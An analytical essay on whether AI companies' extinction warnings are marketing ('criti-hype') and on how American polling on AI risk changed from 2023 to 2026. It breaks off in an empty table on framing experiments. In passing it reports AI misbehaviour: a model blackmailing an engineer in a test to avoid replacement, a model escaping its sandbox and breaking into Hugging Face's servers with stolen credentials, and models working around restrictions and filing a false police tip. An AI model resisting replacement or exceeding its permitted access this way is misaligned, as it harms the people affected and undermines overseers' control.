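Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* in a 2021 essay. Richard Seymour's Jacobin article *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, a critic who warns that an advertising algorithm can control voters' minds has accepted the advertising company's claims about how well its product works.

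*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that can't do what its makers claim, argues that criti-hype leads to bad laws. Its example is "emotion AI", software that supposedly reads people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, which the paper considers a mythical danger. A rule against mass manipulation would do nothing for a job applicant whom the software wrongly rejects. Campaigners then persuaded lawmakers to focus on harms the software really causes.

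The word "criti-hype" originally described outside critics and journalists. The German journal Umbau used it this way in *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, complaining that the media had uncritically repeated an open letter's dramatic claims about AI risk. By 2026 some writers were using it for the companies themselves. Jones defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". This is a more serious accusation, because a company that exaggerates its own dangers to attract investors is deceiving people rather than making a gullible journalist's mistake.

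### The sales-pitch argument

The accusation has two premises:

- **Premise 1.** Saying that AI could destroy humanity makes AI look powerful.
- **Premise 2.** Looking powerful helps AI companies with investors, journalists or regulators.
- **Conclusion.** People should discount the companies' warnings.

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, defends the first premise in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He reasons that a customer who believes AI can end civilisation will also trust it with office email. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since the open letter of March 2023, and he thinks only an extraordinarily powerful technology could justify such sums.

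Ordinary customers don't seem to draw this inference. After more than three years of prominent extinction warnings, most people still found AI only modestly useful, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that Americans still think AI performs worse than people at every task the pollsters asked about in both 2023 and 2026. Investors may reason differently, but they could also see ChatGPT's popularity and the companies' revenue, so the growth in investment doesn't show that fear attracted any of it.

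The second premise is plausible for the press. Jones says that other companies would pay a lot for a tenth of the coverage that AI companies get. The premise looks doubtful for customers. The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, compares AI companies to a firm selling a microwave that will paralyse its owners and might kill them. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argues that the founders are now baffled that people took them at their word. According to Axios, the companies were already panicking about public dislike of AI before the September 2026 warnings.

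There is little evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe attract investors or put them off. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, doubts the executives' motives but notes that AI shares fell during that month's warnings. Share prices fall for many reasons, so a few days of losses don't prove that the warnings hurt business. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) gives a better reason to doubt that they help it. As OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, they were trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound and governments that their models were acceptably safe. Talk of extinction from senior staff doesn't make either task easier.

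In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by calling for more research. He thinks AI companies divert attention from current harms to future ones and portray themselves as the only people able to control the danger. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly describes the companies as having become "indispensable intermediaries between civilization and its potential destroyer".

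Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, bases his case on a sequence of events. US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken the AI Act.

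The sequence fits his theory, but also the simpler explanation that officials began to worry when AI systems became much more capable. He attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, although a non-profit published it and many academics signed it. He also observes that the nuclear industry, whose product really can cause disasters, always played down the risk. If frightening regulators were a good way to avoid regulation, other industries would probably have tried it.

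The companies don't always ask for weak rules, either. In 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation and said transparency alone was no longer enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Jones says such calls make people suspect *regulatory capture*, in which a company supports rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This does happen in other industries. But someone who suspects capture when a company supports regulation, and profit-protection when it opposes regulation, will find a selfish motive whatever the company says.

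### Whether the critics think the danger is real

Critics of the warnings distrust the industry but disagree about the risk itself. *Talking existential risk into being* applies the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between challenging a speaker on truth, on truthfulness (whether the speaker means it) and on rightness (whether it is appropriate to say it). A claim can fail one of these tests and pass the others.

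Seymour disputes the truth of the warnings, but he doesn't doubt that Coxon believes what he says. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers may say that a model "wants" something because this helps them predict its behaviour, but he thinks they go wrong when they treat that supposed want as a cause that can produce further wants, such as wanting to avoid being switched off. His argument doesn't depend on whether anyone has made money from AI.

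In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says that the industry imposed the extinction story on the public. In his account, technology companies cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations most people can't understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed" in news about AI, where journalists assume that the people who make the technology know best.

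In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the technology critic Paris Marx (2026) agrees with readers who think the warnings sound like science fiction, and considers environmental damage the greater threat. Jones accuses the companies of crying wolf but calls the threat "very real" and mentions rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure. He objects to exaggeration because he thinks it makes people take those dangers less seriously.

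| Critic | Is the danger real? | Are the warners sincere? | Harms or problems that get too little attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serazio | It can be | Leaves this open | How companies market AI |
| Kayser-Bril | Says the claims rest more on films than on facts | Doubts it | Discrimination, deepfakes |
| Ball | No | Thinks they believe the myth of their own genius | The industry's control of the debate |
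| Marx | Sceptical | Doubts it | Environmental damage |
| Jones | Yes, but exaggerated | Doubts it | Copyright theft, bias, environmental damage |
| Seymour in Jacobin | No | Accepts that Coxon is | Damage AI is already doing |
| Lennard | Leaves this open | Thinks it doesn't matter | Data centres, AI in war |

Lennard's complaint that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid known harms could be right or wrong regardless of how high the extinction risk is. Such talk need not distract people from known harms, since they can worry about two things at once, as many did about COVID-19 and climate change. Legislators are more constrained, because a parliament can debate only so many bills in a year.

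*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that critics have made their case mostly in the media and that hardly any academic works develop it systematically. This may be why critics so often attack the companies' motives instead of making an argument about the risk.

### Warners who have little to sell

Many of the prominent people who warn about AI catastrophe don't run AI companies. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded, and Seymour himself points out that such fears were part of the justification for starting the company. So the companies can't have invented the warning to sell their products, though they may have found it useful later.

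Hinton left Google in 2023. According to Ball, he told the BBC in September 2026 that an extinction risk above 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable". A former employee may still own shares in the company or want attention, but no longer speaks for it.

Ball thinks the line between the industry's boosters and its doomers is less clear than it looks. If he is right, a researcher who resigns may still share the industry's beliefs about how powerful its technology is. Other critics question how much the warners gave up. Gizmodo points out that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only a few months and gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted his warning. The Daily Wire, on the political right, calls his message a "pitch" for government regulation. Arranging an interview in advance shows that he wanted an audience, as one would expect of anyone who thought humanity was in danger.

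Some people who stayed have also said things that seem bad for business. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly supported Coxon and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), his colleague Samuel Marks added that employees were generally more concerned the more senior they were. Seymour calls Hubinger's statement officially sanctioned, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* says he made it unprompted.

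Kayser-Bril finds it revealing that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in 2023 observed it. The Next Web calls this "not hypocrisy but a trap", in which each company believes that if it stopped, a less careful rival would take the lead. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) likewise replies that commercial competition makes the race hard to stop and that people in it should still voice their concerns. Worried and cynical executives would both keep building AI in such a race, so we can learn little from this about which kind they are.

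A company can make its warning more believable by giving something up for it. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, the company said it would soon release Astra broadly and limit the most powerful cybersecurity features to trusted testers. The short delay probably cost OpenAI some revenue, but it also led to a news story about how powerful its next product was.

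### What a motive can show

The sales-pitch argument needs another step between its premises and its conclusion. A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would be less likely to give it when there is no danger. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. With made-up but plausible numbers, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Listener's new estimate |
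|---|---|---|---|
| Careful outsider | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Company that profits from alarm | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Employee who would lose a job by speaking | 50% | 2% | 74% |

The company's warning leaves the estimate at 10%. The listener should ignore the warning, but has no reason to think the danger less likely than before. Similarly, a driver who distrusts the mechanic knows nothing new about her brakes and should have somebody else look at them.

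The employee's warning greatly raises the listener's estimate of the danger because few people would sacrifice a job for something they knew to be false. The sacrifice is good evidence of honesty but poor evidence of competence, since people also make sacrifices for sincere mistakes. If Newport is right that a mistaken ideology is widespread in the industry, its employees might often warn of a danger that doesn't exist. Raising the 2% in the table to 40% to reflect this would reduce the listener's new estimate from 74% to 12%.

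For the same reason, a hundred warnings from people who work together and read the same books are much weaker evidence than a hundred from people who reached their conclusions separately.

### Models too dangerous to sell

The sales-pitch argument is harder to apply to what employees told Axios in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

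A marketing department is very unlikely to say that the company's next product may be impossible to sell and that its leaders can't be trusted with it. The companies' own statements were milder. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

A determined critic could still reply that calling a model "too powerful to release" is an old advertising tactic, which Marcus traces to GPT-2. Investors might be pleased to hear that the companies have much stronger unreleased models, especially since some people expect the companies to sell specialised products based on those models without releasing the models. Outsiders also can't question anonymous sources or inspect the models.

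The charge of hype has also become harder to sustain. Criti-hype means accepting exaggerated claims about a technology, but some claims about unreleased models are not exaggerated. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used one to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Critics can therefore no longer assume that companies are boasting whenever they call their models powerful, although the proof doesn't show that the model is dangerous or hard to control.

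### Distrust of the companies and disbelief in the risk

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 45% of adults said they had no trust at all in these leaders and 29% said "not so much", while 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot.

Most people in the same sample who distrusted AI leaders were still concerned about the danger. 74% of the sample had little or no trust in the leaders, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% must therefore have been both (74 + 73 − 100), which is nearly two-thirds of those who distrusted the leaders. Few of them should have been concerned if they thought the companies had made up the danger.

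The pollsters asked about trust in general, but people can distrust an executive for opposite reasons. Marx's readers may think the companies exaggerate the danger to make money, while the employees who spoke to Mills feared that their executives were taking it too lightly. Someone who shares the employees' suspicion will hear a company's warning and wonder whether the truth is worse. This distrust also gives people a reason to want outside supervision, and 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development.

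Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, trust fell further, from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

The share of young adults who thought AI did more harm than good also rose, from 36% to 47%, the largest increase of any age group. If distrust mainly led people to dismiss AI's dangers, we would expect the group that lost the most trust to become less worried. But Gallup asked about businesses and harms in general, so its results don't measure what young people think about extinction or AI companies.

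To find out how much it matters who gives an AI warning, researchers would have to show people the same warning under different names, as Hovland and Weiss did with their articles. No published study seems to have done this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes fairly close. It randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article that didn't mention extinction. But each author's passage made a different argument, so if Russell's readers became more worried than Aschenbrenner's, the study couldn't show whether the name or the argument was responsible.

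A better experiment would give all participants the same description of one real incident, but attribute it to the company's chief executive, an employee who had resigned, or a university researcher with no ties to the industry. Participants would say how likely they thought a similar incident was and, separately, whether the speaker seemed knowledgeable and honest. If suspicion of the companies makes people reject evidence, the chief executive's version should persuade them least, and the difference between versions should be largest among people who trust AI companies least.

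## Public concern and reactions to misalignment evidence, 2023 to 2026

If people have grown tired of warnings about AI, opinion polls should show it by now. Since spring 2023 Americans have heard warnings from researchers, company heads and departing employees. Since 2025 they have also read about real AI models that deceived or disobeyed the people running them.

### What fatigue would look like

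If people have alarm fatigue, their concern or attention should fall as warnings accumulate. An incident in 2026 should also raise concern less than a similar one in 2023. People who have heard the most warnings should respond least, as Ukrainians in the areas with the most air-raid alerts did by late summer 2022.

Concern could also fall because people worry less about AI when nobody is warning them about it. To distinguish this from alarm fatigue, we need to know whether concern fell while warnings were frequent or after they became less frequent.

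A rise in concern doesn't rule out fatigue, because people might have become even more worried if they had never heard the earlier warnings. But it does mean any fatigue was too weak to cancel out whatever was worrying them. Polls are weaker evidence about attention, since someone who skips every article about AI can still tell a pollster that AI worries them.

### YouGov's repeated question

Most surveys about AI capture opinion at a single moment, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out. However, the polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI could end the human race.

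On 3 April, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI could end humanity. Critics suspected that the preceding question, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", had steered people's answers. YouGov therefore ran a second poll a few days later that moved the question about the pause to after the one about extinction, listed eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. In both polls, 46% were concerned.

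| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Very concerned | People polled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | 19% | 20,810 |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% | 18% | 1,000 |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | 18% | 1,989 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | – | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | – | – |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | 16% | 1,112 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% | 18% | 1,099 |

Concern had slipped a little by November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and had fallen to 36% a year later, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing news site. A poll of about 1,100 people can easily be off by four points but is unlikely to be off by ten, so the fall since April 2023 was almost certainly real.

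People may have worried less because they were hearing less about the danger. This explanation is simpler than fatigue and fits the timing better. Warnings were most frequent in spring 2023, when concern was high, and concern reached its low point after the public debate had moved on to AI's opportunities.

Concern rose again when warnings and reports of misbehaving models returned. YouGov (2025) found an increase from 37% to 43% between March and June. The margin of error on the difference between two polls of this size is about five and a half points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole increase. YouGov (2026) found 45%, which is too close to 43% to count as a further rise.

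Habituation could also produce this pattern, since a faded response recovers after a quiet spell. It is a little surprising that concern in April 2026 had only returned to its April 2023 level. In April 2023 the public had seen ChatGPT and an open letter. Three years later it had also heard about models that blackmailed and deceived people in tests, so a fully attentive public might have been more worried. But people had also used chatbots for three years without a catastrophe, which is a sensible reason to worry less.

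The total also doesn't show how much concern changed within age groups. In the second April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. By April 2026 the two groups were almost level, at 43% and 44%. Each group contained at most a few hundred people, but the 17-point fall among adults under 30 is too large to dismiss as noise.

Any fatigue in these figures is probably among young adults, who may well have heard more about AI online than older people have. But the share of young adults who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good has risen sharply since 2023, so they have not become more relaxed about AI in general. They may have tired of the extinction message in particular, or become more concerned about more immediate problems such as finding a first job.

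By September 2026 opinion had also divided along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged, at 44% compared with 45%. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults and moderates' views had not changed, the national figure would be four or five points above its 2023 level.

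Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. Answers to this broader question have changed less over time.

| Date | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

Concern jumped by 14 points in the months when ChatGPT became popular and the first prominent warnings appeared, then barely moved for three years. This counts against a general decline in concern, though it could still be a sign of fatigue, because later evidence changed hardly any minds. But respondents can choose only between more excited, more concerned, and equally both, so someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times.

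### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked about loss of control over AI in September and October 2026, after a summer and early autumn full of AI news. Futurism's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) presents another poll from the same week. Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) describes a third, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

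| Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, in Futurism | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds said at least "moderate" |
| CBS News | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 38% very and 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | About 8 in 10 said extremely or very |

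The gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45% from April doesn't show that concern rose by 28 points. Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to human survival, which is easier to believe in than actual extinction. People can also call something very important for the government without thinking it likely to go wrong, as most of us do with bridge safety.

Small changes in wording can produce odd results. In a separate YouGov survey, 41% of people said they were concerned that *a technology* would end the human race, fewer than the 45% who were concerned about AI doing so, although AI is a technology. In April 2023, people had likewise expressed slightly more concern about AI ending humanity than about humanity ending from any cause. Naming a specific danger seems to help people imagine it.

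People appear much less worried about AI when they have to choose among dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 16% included robots or AI, while 55% included nuclear war and 34% climate change. People who say they are concerned about AI may still think several other disasters are more likely.

Answers about slowing AI depend just as much on the choices offered. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify an outright pause. In April 2023, between 57% and 69% had supported a pause in YouGov's polls, depending on the wording, but YouGov asked about a six-month pause on only some kinds of AI, so the difference does not establish that support fell. Quinnipiac offered a middle option, and 47% chose to slow development while 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate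 their safety. CBS likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The autumn polls therefore cannot show how much concern had risen, but they do show that the public had not stopped listening altogether after years of robot films and warnings. In the Politico poll, only 22% thought the risk of AI destroying humanity was very small or zero, while three times as many thought it was at least moderate.

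Americans seem to worry about more than the rogue AI of films. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

### Blackmail in a test

Evidence of misalignment reached a wide audience in 2025. In May, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test. The model was working as an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In many runs, it threatened to reveal the affair. The next month, Anthropic reported similar behaviour in models from other companies.

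Readers could easily recognise the story of a machine that schemes to avoid replacement from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They could also dismiss the result, because the researchers had invented the company and deliberately given the model few other ways to avoid replacement. This objection concerns the design of the test, and its strength does not depend on whether the story is familiar.

The rise from 37% to 43% in YouGov's poll of late June 2025, shortly after both reports, is consistent with the laboratory findings having worried people, but they may have contributed only a little. Americans seem to have been growing more negative about AI in general, as other concerns rose almost as much. Between March and June, the share who were very concerned about deepfakes went from 58% to 63%, about dependence on technology from 45% to 50%, and about fewer face-to-face interactions from 41% to 46%.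 The blackmail findings gave people no reason to expect that last change.

### Skynet Day

The next major incident came in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment, reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it was the first incident of its kind. People began to call 22 July "Skynet Day", after the network in *The Terminator*.

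The news agency article *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) opens with a joke that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, did warn us. It compares the escape to the dinosaurs of *Jurassic Park* learning to open a door and the alien queen of *Aliens* learning to use a lift. But it also states that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

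In this case familiarity led mainly to recognition. The writers used the film to take an obscure computer intrusion more seriously and to explain quickly why it mattered. *Jurassic Park* may be the better comparison. A dinosaur that opens a door is dangerous, without hating its keepers or becoming self-aware, because it can do something they had assumed it couldn't.

The article also shows how a familiar film can draw attention to the wrong problem. Much of its second half concerns military AI, including Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people by how likely they are to be militants. Such systems raise serious moral questions, but the Israeli military says analysts examine the targets independently, so by its account the concern is how people use the system. The OpenAI model, by contrast, had done something its makers did not intend. A reader whom the article persuaded to support a ban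 on autonomous weapons would have learned little about how to prevent another model from escaping.

Specialists also treated the incident as new. Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, told his colleagues to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident". Researchers who had long warned of such an event felt vindicated, while others saw it as an argument for better AI defences.

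It is harder to say how much the intrusion changed public opinion. In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, AP-NORC found 64%. However, 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, compared with hardly any of AP-NORC's. Among people who gave an opinion, the share was about 75% in February and 65% in October. The two organisations worded their questions differently, so this difference is not good evidence of a fall, but there is no sign of a jump.

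Most people already thought AI was advancing too quickly before July. YouGov (2026) found majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans holding this view in late May and early June. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives also changed little between Quinnipiac's March poll and its September poll, when it was 53%. Perhaps people saw no connection between a break-in at a company they had never heard of and their own use of a chatbot.

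### A resignation and a false tip

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, the colleague who publicly supported him, estimated a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years. On 12 September, Amodei called on the leading American AI companies to work together to slow development, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

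Coxon's post drew an enormous audience and set off weeks of coverage, even though its central claim was an old one. This is strong evidence against a general loss of attention, because if people had stopped listening to the claim, his post should have attracted less attention than earlier warnings. However, views don't show how many people read to the end or believed him.

Who gave the warning and when may have mattered more than its content. Coxon had given up a job to speak, less than two months after a real AI model had broken into a company. Public resignations were hardly new by 2026, but it was unusual for a company's own head of alignment research to support one, and that novelty may have helped too.

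In the Politico poll, 26% of respondents dismissed the warnings, saying AI leaders were talking about existential risk as a marketing stunt. People can distrust these leaders' motives without being bored with the subject. About two-thirds of respondents in the same poll saw at least a moderate danger, so the dismissive group was a minority.

We don't know how much of this concern was due to Coxon. Nobody seems to have asked the same people the same question just before and just after his post, and Amodei's proposal followed within days. The timing suggests that the warnings also had some effect outside the United States. After a week of warnings that September, YouGov published results for Britain under the headline *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

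Anthropic disclosed a less cinematic kind of misalignment on 9 October. During tests and internal use, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. Anthropic considered the harm minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

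The police called it "unacceptable" that the company had taken two months to detect and report the false tip. They responded as they might to a firm that had kept quiet about a chemical spill, and such a complaint doesn't depend on any opinion about rogue AI. Premise 3 of the argument about AI warnings is that people class real evidence with films about rogue AI. This reaction is a problem for that premise, because at least some evidence reaches people as an ordinary story about a careless company.

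The report may also have been easier to ignore because a false tip in a spam folder lacks the drama of a film plot, and a reader could reasonably think that it did no harm. The main autumn polls had come out by 9 October, so they can't show whether the report worried anyone.

### Other explanations for the rise

Warnings and incidents changed between late 2024 and September 2026, but by the end of that period far more people were also using AI, many feared for their jobs, companies were building enormous data centres, and AI had become a political issue.

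Wider use of AI could raise concern if seeing what it can do worries people. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools fairly or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, a higher share than among the public as a whole. Both groups have presumably heard more warnings than most people, so their higher concern is some evidence against the fatigue hypothesis. But worried people may also read more about AI, and the frequent users in 2023 may have been more worried partly because they were young.

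AI use can't explain the whole pattern, because concern fell between 2023 and late 2024 while people kept adopting AI. Frequent users are also fairly optimistic about AI in other respects, though they may still find its power unsettling. In June 2025, 51% of those who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society.

Fear of job losses seems an obvious cause of public concern about AI. Separate results from Pew Research Center (2026) show that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture a train of self-driving trucks running day and night on his local motorway.

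Yet workers' fear for their own jobs did not follow the same path as fear of extinction.

| Date | Workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | 35% |
| March 2024 | 35% |
| August 2024 | 34% |
| June 2025 | 35% |
| April 2026 | 36% |

This line is almost flat, while concern about extinction fell by ten points and then recovered. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry dropped from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, as concern about extinction was rising. Fear of unemployment may explain why people dislike AI, but it doesn't explain the change in concern about extinction very well.

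Data centres had become prominent in major election races by October 2026, according to Ortutay and Sanders. People angry about a new one nearby might give harsher answers to every question about AI, including the one about extinction. A local data centre is not itself a reason to expect extinction, so the effect would have to work through general hostility to the industry. Pollsters could check this by comparing towns that face a new data centre with similar towns that don't.

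Polls offer some evidence of such a general mood. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in April 2026. Concern about extinction rose over much the same period. Some people may therefore use the extinction question to express dislike of where AI is going. Others may have come to dislike AI because they think it could kill them, and the polls can't distinguish between these explanations.

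Party politics probably explains part of the change in 2026. President Trump resisted slowing AI development because he thought China would gain an advantage, and 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Liberals who dislike Trump have a new reason to sound worried about a technology he supports. In August 2025, 12% of Democrats counted AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, compared with 18% of Republicans. By April 2026, Democrats were slightly more concerned than Republicans on YouGov's usual question, 52% to 48%, and by September liberals were 17 points ahead of conservatives.

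Conservatives are the more interesting group for studying fatigue because they saw the same incidents as everybody else but were no more concerned in September 2026 than in 2023. Fatigue might explain this, or loyalty to a president who wanted AI to move faster might have cancelled out the effect of the news. Their concern didn't fall either, so even these two influences together did not make them dismiss the danger. In the Politico poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, not far below the 70% of Harris voters.

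### Concern without priority

People who say they fear extinction from AI do not necessarily consider it a top political issue. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

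A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who thought extinction likely and did rank AI that highly. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, about the same share as among voters in general. Rounding makes the 7% imprecise, but a belief in human extinction had little effect on what people wanted from the government.

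But "don't care" is a harsh description. Voters could name only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent has a good reason to put prices first. Voters may also think extinction is a century away, or that the government can't prevent it. Research on fear appeals suggests that frightened people do little when they have no useful step to take. And some people who tell a pollster that extinction is "likely" may not believe it in the way they believe the things they act on in daily life.

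In April 2023, when warnings of catastrophic AI risk had only just reached the wider public, Rethink Priorities had already found little daily worry about AI alongside wide support for regulating it. Alarm fatigue could also produce this gap, but attributing AI's low priority to fatigue would require evidence that its priority was once higher.

Jain's poll also came before the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, so AI may have moved up the list since then. The AP-NORC poll doesn't show whether it has, because respondents could call as many goals important as they liked and didn't have to choose between them. Similar shares considered keeping AI under human control and protecting workers highly important. A much smaller share, slightly under half, said the same of competing with China.

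## What framing experiments on AI risk found

Polls measure how worried people are about AI, but not what made them worried. To learn what effect a warning has, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others. *Framing* is the choice of which aspect of a risk to emphasize, such as extinction, lost jobs or a particular incident, and a framing experiment compares the effects of different choices.

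### How a framing experiment works

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a typical design. The institute tested ways of explaining AI bias on 7,867 American adults in three online surveys between July 2022 and March 2023. Researchers randomly assigned each participant either to read a short message or to go straight to the questions. Those who got a message had to spend at least 30 seconds on it.

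Because participants are assigned to groups at random, the groups should on average be alike in age, politics and everything else. If one group then answers differently, the message is the likely cause. Some studies question the same people before and after a message, without a comparison group. This is cheaper, but the evidence is weaker because people may change their answers to match what they guess the researchers hope to hear.

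An experiment that shows people a single message measures only the effect of one more warning, added to however many they have already heard. If their answers change, they still respond to warnings, though they might have responded more strongly a few years earlier. They may give the same answers because they are tired of the subject or because the message is dull. To detect a decline in response, researchers would have to run the same experiment in different years or give the same people several warnings.

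Most participants in these experiments are also paid to read. Someone who skips every article about AI at home will read one in a survey, so the experiments do not detect any fatigue that consists of ignoring the articles.

### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

*Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in which the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Such complaints rest on the *distraction hypothesis*, the idea that warnings of extinction make people care less about the harm AI already does.

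In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them American. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Two other groups read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

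The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will pass by chance, so they also applied a stricter standard. Asterisks mark the results that met it.

| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
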